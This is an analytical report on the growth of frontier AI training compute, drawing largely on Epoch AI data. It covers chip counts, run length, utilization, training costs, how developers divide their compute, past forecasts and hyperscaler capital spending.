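
Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of these factors, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. The range covers the middle 80% of results from repeating the analysis on random resamples of the models.

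| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Each share is one factor's proportion of the factors' combined logarithmic growth. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth, less than the 4.2-fold growth in the models' recorded compute, because some models lack data for some factors.

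More chips and longer runs raise a run's compute and cost in equal proportion, together by a factor of 2.6 a year. If the price of a chip also rises by 15% a year, as MIT researchers found for Nvidia's data center GPUs, the cost of a run triples each year, which matches the comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4. Only faster chips and higher utilization let compute grow faster than cost.

A developer that trains for six months instead of three doubles the run's compute and amortized cost without buying more chips, though the chips can't do other work until the run ends. About a third of the growth in frontier compute came from longer runs, and so didn't require larger clusters.

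This source of growth will run out. While a long run is under way, better algorithms and chips become available that a later start could have used. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date, lasts L years, and uses the technology available when it starts. If progress multiplies the value of an hour of computing by e^g each year, the run's result is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With its uncertainty about both rates, the institute gives a range from 6 to 14 months.

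Training time for the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Once training time stops growing, the other factors will have to grow 1.4 times as fast as before to keep compute growing fivefold a year. Developers could train on more chips at once, perhaps across several sites, but they would have to buy those chips or take them from other work.

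In one respect, the formula makes longer runs look worse than they are, because a developer can add new chips during a run, though changing the algorithm is harder.

Utilization is the remaining factor, and FLOP per dollar rises almost in proportion to it. Developers raise it by improving their software, dividing work more evenly among chips, and recovering faster from failures. Larger clusters make all of this harder, since more chips must exchange data and any one of them can fail. The BLOOM team reached 48% utilization on 384 A100s, a tiny cluster by current standards.

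Epoch AI found utilization figures for only 22 of the models. Utilization rose by about 10% a year, with a 90% interval from no growth to 20%. This is weak evidence for a real improvement, but it suggests that larger clusters haven't made frontier runs much less efficient. Utilization couldn't keep improving at that rate for long, because starting from 35%, it would reach 70%, the top of the usual range, in about seven years.

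Small differences in utilization can greatly affect a comparison of two models. If utilization was 40% in GPT-4's run and 28% in Grok 4's, that difference would explain the whole decline in the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar. Neither developer has published the utilization of its run.

### Forecasts of billion-dollar runs

In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025, Fortune reported. In April 2024, he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4's $40 million and expected the largest publicly announced run to reach $1 billion later, at the start of 2027.

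Amodei's forecasts were far too high as forecasts of what a run uses up. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all of its final training runs in 2024. The most expensive 2024 model in the cost table is Meta's Llama 3.1, at $50 million, or $170 million on AgentWiki's figures. The most expensive 2025 model is Grok 4, at no more than a twentieth of the $10 billion Amodei had thought possible.

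Amodei may have meant the cost of the hardware that a developer has to buy, in which case his predictions were more accurate. The hardware for xAI's Colossus 1, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. His forecast for 2024 was hardly bold on this reading, because GPT-4's hardware had already cost an estimated $800 million two years earlier. Cottier and colleagues understood his 2024 statement to mean amortized cost. On that reading, the prediction was ambitious even for a chief executive who was raising money for larger models and so had reasons to expect them soon, because his company had spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023.

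The 2.4-fold trend was more accurate, though somewhat too low. It implies $300 million for a leading run in July 2025, compared with $388 million to $500 million for Grok 4. The 3.5-fold rate implies $730 million, which is too high.

No public estimate for a 2026 training run is higher than the one for Grok 4. Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, shows no model that was more expensive. AgentWiki puts a "GPT-5 class" model of 2026 at $500 million or more, but it doesn't name the model.

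Missing records are a more likely explanation than a halt in spending. If costs have grown 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, the most expensive run would now cost $1.3 billion to $2.9 billion. Developers can afford that, since Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

Computing at a new site costs the owner $0.78 per hour for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 90-day training run on all of Colossus 2 would cost about $2.5 billion, including a share of the building. At 35% utilization, the run would reach 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. A billion-dollar run may therefore already have taken place, around when Cottier and colleagues expected it, but no developer has published the figures that would confirm it.

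## How much of the compute goes to frontier training runs

A training run on all of Colossus 2 would still occupy only a small part of the world's AI chips. Many companies share those chips, and each company divides its own between training, experiments and serving customers. The size of the largest run is therefore a product of several factors:

largest run = world's running compute × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × length of run × utilization

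The world's compute is growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year. For the largest training run to grow by a factor of 5 a year, some of the other factors that determine its size also have to rise.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each developer, covering research, training and serving. The table shows these alongside Epoch AI's estimates for a year earlier, all in H100-equivalents.

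| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0-fold |
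| Total | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | – | 4.2-fold |

(SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX has bought.)

The quality of the evidence varies widely. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The estimate for SpaceXAI comes mostly from the company's own statements about its two Memphis sites. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to its AI lab. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Its finance chief said the cloud business took about half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

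The world had bought chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If a chip takes three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and the five would have used about 47%, because the longer delay also lowers the number of chips Google and Meta had running. OpenAI alone used 11% to 15%.

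Nobody has a full account of the rest. Some of it runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks. Analysts think these systems use about half of Meta's chips, which would be 5% of the world's running compute. An unknown amount goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models, and work on images, biology and robotics.

The five developers' share seems to be rising. They used the equivalent of 22% of all chips sold by the end of 2024 and 31% a year later, because their compute grew 4.2-fold while the world's tripled. But a second method casts some doubt on the increase. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, it got nearly the same result for 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for 2024 (506,000). By that method, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, only slightly faster than the world's. Anthropic's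 growth may be overstated too, since its reported spending rose only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

The best breakdown of a frontier developer's compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so OpenAI would have incurred $2 billion in research compute costs in 2024. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

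Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final training run. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Satellite images and other evidence suggest that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Renting an H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, and the middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI converted estimated FLOP into rental costs.

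| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year are projections. The final runs' share stays small under other assumptions, though. If every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of R&D compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years, R&D came to $7 billion and the final runs were 7% of it, compared with about 10% in the main estimate.

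A training run can account for a small share of a year's spending and still use a large share of the chips for a few months. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of the year. The GPT-4.5 training run would then have used between a fifth and a half of that capacity while it lasted.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller companies from China, show the same pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, and found that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Hailuo 02, a video model whose size is a guess, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost.

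These are shares of dollars. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs, during debugging and after failures, while engineers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilization and its other R&D 20%, the 9.6% of R&D dollars spent on final runs produced 16% of the R&D FLOP.

In 2025, OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute, split roughly evenly between R&D and serving. Serving accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $9.5 billion increase from 2024. R&D spending still grew by about 60%, but there is no sign that the largest final training run grew with it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI also trained a larger model that year, the share of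 its compute spending that went to its largest run fell by more than half.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). That is surprising for a company whose revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. There is no public figure for how much of the R&D spending went to final training runs.

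AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that, in its scenario, a leading developer will come to devote about 20% of its compute to actual training runs, compared with 35% to experiments and 20% to synthetic training data. The projected share for training runs is still well above OpenAI's 7%.

### How long a run's share can keep doubling

Suppose that the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold. If runs stay the same length and utilization doesn't change, the largest run's share of the world's chips has to double every year:

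share after t years = starting share × (5 ÷ 2.5)^t

Grok 4's training run provides a plausible starting share. At 35% utilization, it took about 17 million H100-days. If xAI used all 200,000 chips then in Colossus 1, the run lasted about 12 weeks and occupied roughly 2% of the world's running compute. The table starts from 2% and shows two variations. In one, runs begin at three months and lengthen by 40% a year until they reach 8.6 months, the best length found in the calculation above, alongside run costs. In the other, runs stay the same length but the world's compute triples every year.

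| Year | Runs of constant length | Runs that lengthen | World compute tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| 5 | 64% | 22% | 26% |
| 6 | 128% | 45% | 43% |
| 7 | – | 89% | 71% |
| 8 | – | 179% | 119% |

If runs stay the same length, the trend becomes physically impossible before the sixth year. The practical limit comes much earlier, because by the third year the run would need more than OpenAI's share of the world's chips at the end of 2025. Starting from 1% instead of 2% would add only one year.

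A training run of 8.6 months does 2.9 times as much work as a three-month run on the same chips. If the share of compute going to frontier runs doubles every year, it takes about 18 months to grow by the same factor, so longer runs can replace that much growth in total. After that, the share has to double every year again.

A developer can put off the limit by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry's annual capex, already close to $1 trillion, more than doubled every year.

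So far, the largest known run hasn't needed a growing share of the world's computing capacity. It grew 24-fold between August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Over the same period, capacity grew about 33-fold, if Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold a year is right, so the largest run's share would have fallen by about a quarter. Across the 90% interval for capacity growth, the change in share ranges from a 60% fall to a 30% rise, well short of doubling every year. The share didn't double each year because chip sales surged in 2023 and the largest known run grew more slowly than fivefold a year. The pressure described by the table begins only if runs return to growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

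### Did competition scatter the compute?

Competition may have kept the largest run smaller, because several companies train similar models at the same time, each on its own cluster. OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. If one company had had all of it and divided it among uses as OpenAI did, its largest run could have been up to 3.5 times as large. At fivefold growth a year, that is a lead of about nine months.

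Competition can reduce the growth rate only while compute is becoming more spread out, and in 2025 it wasn't. Google DeepMind had the most compute of the five at the end of 2024, with 29% of their total. A year later OpenAI had the most, with 28%. There are no comparable figures for all five in 2022, and the field has gained at least one large member since then, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. But if xAI's chips at the end of 2024 had been divided among the other four in proportion to their size, each would have had only 16% more.

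Ownership has also become more concentrated. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This is weaker evidence, since a hyperscaler can rent its chips to dozens of competing developers.

The table compares the division of compute among competitors with the other ways it is divided. The figures are only orders of magnitude, because they combine estimates for the end of 2025 with OpenAI's spending in 2024.

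| Division of compute | Share | Growth in the largest run if the share were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers, out of the world | 38% | 2.6-fold |
| OpenAI, out of the five | 28% | 3.5-fold |
| Final runs, out of OpenAI's compute spending | 7% | 14-fold |

Multiplying the three shares puts OpenAI's final training runs at less than 1% of the world's compute. On a logarithmic scale, how OpenAI divides its own compute accounts for more than half of the gap between the world's compute and those runs, and competition among the five accounts for about a quarter. This supports the explanation that experiments and customers took up the compute. OpenAI's 2025 budget also supports it, since the budget more than doubled while the final run of the company's main model shrank.

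Yet the two explanations overlap. Duplicated final runs are cheap, because even OpenAI spent only about $500 million on final runs in 2024, but duplicated experiments could waste far more. If five companies each spend billions learning that the same idea fails, a breakdown by use counts all of that spending as R&D, even though a single company would have needed to learn this only once. No developer publishes its failed experiments, so the public figures can't show how much of the R&D is duplication.

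Ideas spread through publications, rumors and departing staff, and a company can train its model on a competitor's output. Denain and Wu point out that a follower should therefore need fewer experiments and spend more of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI, so data from these three companies can't establish whether followers generally spend a larger share.

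Competitors also rent chips to each other, which partly offsets the scattering of compute among them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October the deals between the two companies had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. A developer with more chips than its customers need can thus rent them to one with too few.

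A developer with a large cluster doesn't necessarily use all of it for one run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

Serving customers takes chips away from training, but the revenue also pays for chips, so training loses fewer chips than customers use. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice its total compute bill. Without customers, Anthropic could hardly have afforded the R&D compute that now makes up most of that bill.

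### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Until 2024, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant. Around September 2024, they found it worthwhile to do much more post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

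According to Epoch AI, the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. They worked best on smaller models at first, because each experiment took less time and compute. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's better coding models, and Epoch AI believes it had neither the time nor the experimental compute to apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In this case, competition kept the largest run smaller by making OpenAI hurry, without dividing chips among more companies.

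This also explains how the best models could improve while their training compute grew slowly. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold trend is based on the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones.

Epoch AI expected this phase to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and increasing it further would then be as expensive as increasing pretraining compute.

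The shift toward reinforcement learning makes it harder to divide compute into training, experiments and serving. During reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time producing answers, so the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve customers. They also run at lower utilization than in pretraining. If pretraining runs at 25% of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 10%, moving $100 million from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the FLOP it buys by 60%. A model's recorded training compute can therefore fall even if its developer spends just as much on the final run.

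Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and estimates of the smaller model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the large model and generate the material. OpenAI reportedly recorded $3 billion of "training" spending in 2024, six times Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs. Some of the difference is surely failed or preparatory runs, and some may be synthetic-data work that contributed directly to the released models, but the public figures don't separate the two.

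## Why a spending surge can leave the compute trend unchanged

The fivefold trend looks puzzling because of a short argument:

1. AI spending grew faster after 2022 than before.
2. The compute used in frontier training runs kept growing at its earlier rate.
3. So either compute per dollar fell behind its usual gains, or the extra money went to something other than frontier runs, or the old trend already required spending to accelerate.

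All three steps have weak points.

### Whose spending accelerated

Spending did accelerate across the industry as a whole. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or 28% a year. It dipped to $154 billion in 2023, then rose 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, and its total for 2026 is $777 billion. The acceleration came a year after the surge in chip sales because in 2023 the hyperscalers bought far more AI chips without increasing their total budgets.

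Capex is different from spending on training runs. If "spending" means what developers spend on frontier runs, it grew about threefold a year both before and after GPT-4, so the unchanged compute trend needs no special explanation. This is a serious objection, but the earlier rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest systems grew only 1.6-fold a year between 2015 and 2022, which would mean that run budgets accelerated too.

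### How well the trend held

In 2024, Epoch AI tested the second premise by projecting training compute from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP to the release dates of later models, assuming it grew fourfold or fivefold a year. The last row of the table extends the same calculation to Grok 4.

| Model | Release | Predicted at fourfold | Predicted at fivefold | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
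| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4×10^25 | 8×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4×10^26 | 1.1×10^27 | 5×10^26 |

All three models fall between the two lines, with Grok 4 nearer the lower one. This is good evidence against a large change in either direction, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is so wide that growth could have doubled or halved without being detected.

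The "earlier rate" also depends on the starting year. Compute growth among the ten most compute-intensive models at any time slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI also has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the second premise is fairly well supported up to Grok 4 and mostly an assumption after it.

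### What had to change

The third step follows from the identity for growth rates:

growth of largest run = growth of spending × growth of compute per dollar × growth of the run's share of spending

Suppose the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year throughout. While capex grew 28% a year, the product of compute per dollar and the run's share of capex had to grow 3.9-fold a year. Once capex grew 70% a year, that product had to grow only 2.9-fold. If compute per dollar improved by 40% a year in both periods, growth in the run's share must have slowed from 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold a year.

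The recorded costs show a slowdown of this kind:

| Run | Amortized cost | Hyperscaler capex | Run cost as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $2 million | $97 billion (2020) | 0.002% |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $159 billion (2022) | 0.025% |
| Grok 4 | $500 million | $416 billion (2025) | 0.12% |

Frontier runs' share of capex rose 12-fold in the first two years and about fivefold in the next three, so it kept growing even during the surge. Their share of the world's AI compute did not grow over those three years, because AI chips were becoming a larger part of capex. Capex is only a yardstick in this table, since xAI isn't a hyperscaler and a run uses up only part of the hardware it runs on.

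The list of three possibilities omits delay. The new money may not have reached finished training runs yet. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer investing $30 million to $1 billion in compute waits about six months for its chips, while one investing $10 billion to $30 billion waits two to three years for a very large data center or power plant. The training run then takes months more. On this view, the capex increases of 2024 and 2025 would show up in models from 2026 and 2027, which have the poorest public records. Delay is a plausible explanation for the largest sites, but it can't explain the whole period. Chips bought in the 2023 surge were running long before Grok 4 came out, and delay slows growth only if it is getting longer.

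### Testing the totals

If the money had bought unusually little compute, the gap should appear in the industry's totals. Capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year and chip price-performance 1.49-fold:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so no computing power seems to be missing.

The match is only suggestive, because the three numbers differ in period and scope. The capex trend runs from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, the price-performance trend starts a quarter earlier, and the compute trend starts in 2024 and continues into 2026. Capex includes warehouses and office buildings, while the compute figure includes chips that other companies bought. The uncertainty is also large. Multiplying the low ends of the 90% intervals for capex and price-performance gives 2.3, and multiplying the high ends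 gives 3.0.

Inflation matters less. The 1.49-fold growth in price-performance is in constant dollars, while the capex figure isn't adjusted for inflation. In ordinary dollars, Epoch AI finds price-performance growing 1.45-fold, and the result is still 2.5.

Spending on chips alone gives a closer match. It grew 1.76-fold a year between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025 in Epoch AI's data. Compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year if the GB300 counts at its 8-bit speed, which gives 2.6-fold annual growth in compute. These numbers have to agree because Epoch AI derives chip counts from revenue and assumed prices. But chip spending and capex grew at similar rates, so the simple multiplication works for this period. It works much less well if the period starts one quarter earlier, because chip spending then starts from a lower base and grows 1.97-fold a year.

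Poor value for money is therefore a weak explanation for the period since 2024, but a better one for 2023, when compute per dollar barely changed.

### A steady trend needs exploding budgets

The possibility that the old trend already required more spending is easy to overlook because a constant growth rate sounds like business as usual. To keep training compute growing at a rate c while compute per dollar grows at a rate p, a developer's budget has to grow by

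b = c ÷ p

With c at 5 and p at its historical 1.32 to 1.41, b is 3.5 to 3.8. Even at a constant growth rate, the increase in dollars gets larger each year. At 3.5-fold growth, a $2 million run like GPT-3 is followed a year later by a $7 million run, and a research laboratory can probably find the extra $5 million in its existing budget. After a $40 million run, the increase is $100 million. After a $500 million run, it is $1.25 billion, and most developers would need new investors or a great deal of new revenue to fund it.

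Keeping compute on its trend line took no special effort in 2020, but by 2025 it took something like a spending boom. Without that spending, compute growth would have slowed, so the unchanged trend does not mean the money was wasted.

Developers also need to spend much more on R&D than on final training runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If five developers each spend $500 million on a final run and ten times that on R&D overall, together they need $25 billion a year. Two more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise that to $306 billion. The ratio of R&D spending to the cost of a final run may fall as runs become more expensive, but even half of that $306 billion would nearly equal the hyperscalers' entire capex in 2022.

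The old trend explains why developers had to raise far more money, but annual hyperscaler capex rose by $257 billion between 2022 and 2025, about ten times what the five developers in this example would need. Most of the industry's new spending went to other things, including serving customers and running social networks' recommendation systems.

Chip production also didn't have to surge quite so much for the runs alone. Epoch AI's chip-sales data add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents for 2022, excluding Google's chips before the last quarter. If sales had stayed at that level, the 200,000 chips in Colossus 1 would have taken more than two-thirds of a year's output. But sales were already growing before ChatGPT. If they had grown 2.3-fold a year, as Nvidia's installed base did before the boom, they would have reached about 1.5 million in 2024, and Colossus 1 would have needed 13% of them.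 xAI could probably have built its cluster without the surge in production if it had found investors.

### The largest run on a 2022 budget

How much did bigger budgets contribute? Suppose that from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, no developer ever spent more than GPT-4's $40 million on a run. The only source of growth would be better price-performance, at its usual 32% to 41% a year. By July 2025, 2.9 years later, compute per dollar would have grown 2.2- to 2.7-fold:

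2.1×10^25 × 1.32^2.9 ≈ 4.7×10^25

2.1×10^25 × 1.41^2.9 ≈ 5.7×10^25

The table adds a middle case in which budgets grow at the slow rate that Epoch AI estimated for the largest systems before ChatGPT.

| Run budgets after August 2022 | Budget in July 2025 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $40 million | 4.7–5.7×10^25 |
| Growing 1.6-fold a year | about $160 million | 1.8–2.2×10^26 |
| What happened (Grok 4) | $390–500 million | 5×10^26 |

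If budgets had been frozen, the largest run of 2025 would have been about a tenth the size of Grok 4, and no larger than Gemini Ultra in 2023. Better price-performance alone would not have made a run the size of Grok 4 possible until between late 2031 and early 2034. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for 69% to 75% of the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

Google could have gotten more compute than this on the same budget, because it avoids Nvidia's markup. It trained Gemini Ultra for an estimated $30 million. With $40 million and another year and a half of chip progress, it could have reached about 10^26 FLOP, still only a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

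The calculation assumes that chips would have improved the same way without the boom, which is doubtful. Less demand would have kept Nvidia's margin lower and made chips cheaper, but it would also have given chipmakers less reason to develop the next generation quickly. Neither effect is likely to be large enough to close a tenfold gap in under three years.

### Predictions that cost would end the trend

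Several researchers saw before 2022 that budgets couldn't keep up with compute, though they were mostly looking at a much steeper trend. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Within weeks, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing that fast would soon become unaffordable.

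VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) reports that Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly than tenfold a year. He was right about compute growth but wrong about cost. In December 2019 he told Wired, in an interview that IEEE Spectrum quotes, that an experiment might cost seven figures at the time but would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that." Less than six years later, Grok 4 cost nine figures.

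The most detailed warning, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ten months before ChatGPT. It extended OpenAI's compute trend and estimated the cost from the rental price of Google's chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.64×10^19 FLOP). The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a single training run would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. By June 2026, a run would cost more than annual US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move back by only 11 months.

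They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had. This was a safe conclusion because GPT-3 was already below the trend line when it came out. Almost a year earlier, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the Alignment Forum, had argued that the trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run by July 2025 would have been about a thousand times the size of Grok 4's.

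Lohn and Musser gave two other reasons for a slowdown:

- **Chip supply.** They estimated that 35 million AI chips a year reached data centers, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need all of them for three years. They suspected that their chip count was too high, and it probably was. Epoch AI's data list only about 900,000 of the main AI chips for 2022. With so few chips, the limit would have arrived more than a year sooner.
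- **Coordination.** They called the traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the work much further. At the time, one of the largest models had used 4,480 GPUs. Colossus 1 had 200,000 by early 2025, and there is no clear sign that utilization suffered.

They estimated that training GPT-4, which they imagined as 100 times the size of GPT-3, would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. That is 3.9×10^25 FLOP, within a factor of two of the current estimate for the real model. The agreement is partly luck, since they had to guess the model's size.

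Lohn and Musser were right about the trend they analyzed but too pessimistic about what would replace it. They expected compute growth to slow, though not stop, and future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. A later CSET paper, outlined in *Summary of Scaling AI*, still described demand for the largest models as slowing. Instead, compute growth settled at four- to fivefold a year, and investors were willing to pay for it.

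Their method still works on the slower trend. The next table compares their dates with the dates when a run would reach the same cost if costs grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million.

| One run costs as much as | Lohn and Musser's trend | From Grok 4, at 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 | early 2027 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 | early 2028 |
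| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 | late 2030 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | 2034 |

The two columns use different kinds of cost. At rental prices, which are about twice the amortized cost, each date in the last column would come six or seven months earlier. Under the slower trend, costs still reach the limits of what the economy can support, but about eight years later.

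### How long companies can pay

The industry may run short of money well before a single training run costs as much as the Apollo program, because it has to finance all its chips and buildings, not just the final training runs. Since GPT-4's release, the hyperscalers' cash capex has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, so Epoch AI expected capex to exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Other methods shift that date by about a quarter. On those trends, Oracle's capex had already exceeded its operating cash flow, and Microsoft's would do so around 2028.

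After the crossing, capex grows by a factor of 1.70 a year and the cash available to pay for it by 1.23, so the ratio of capex to cash grows by a factor of 1.38 a year. If both are $780 billion a year when they cross, the companies would have to find about $370 billion from savings or outside investors a year later, and nearly $1.1 trillion the year after that.

The spending is already straining the companies' finances. Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, new shares and large leases. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. All five were still profitable, because amortization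 spreads the cost of a data center over many years.

Outside money will probably be available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and Google chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the program when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay the full price up front. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

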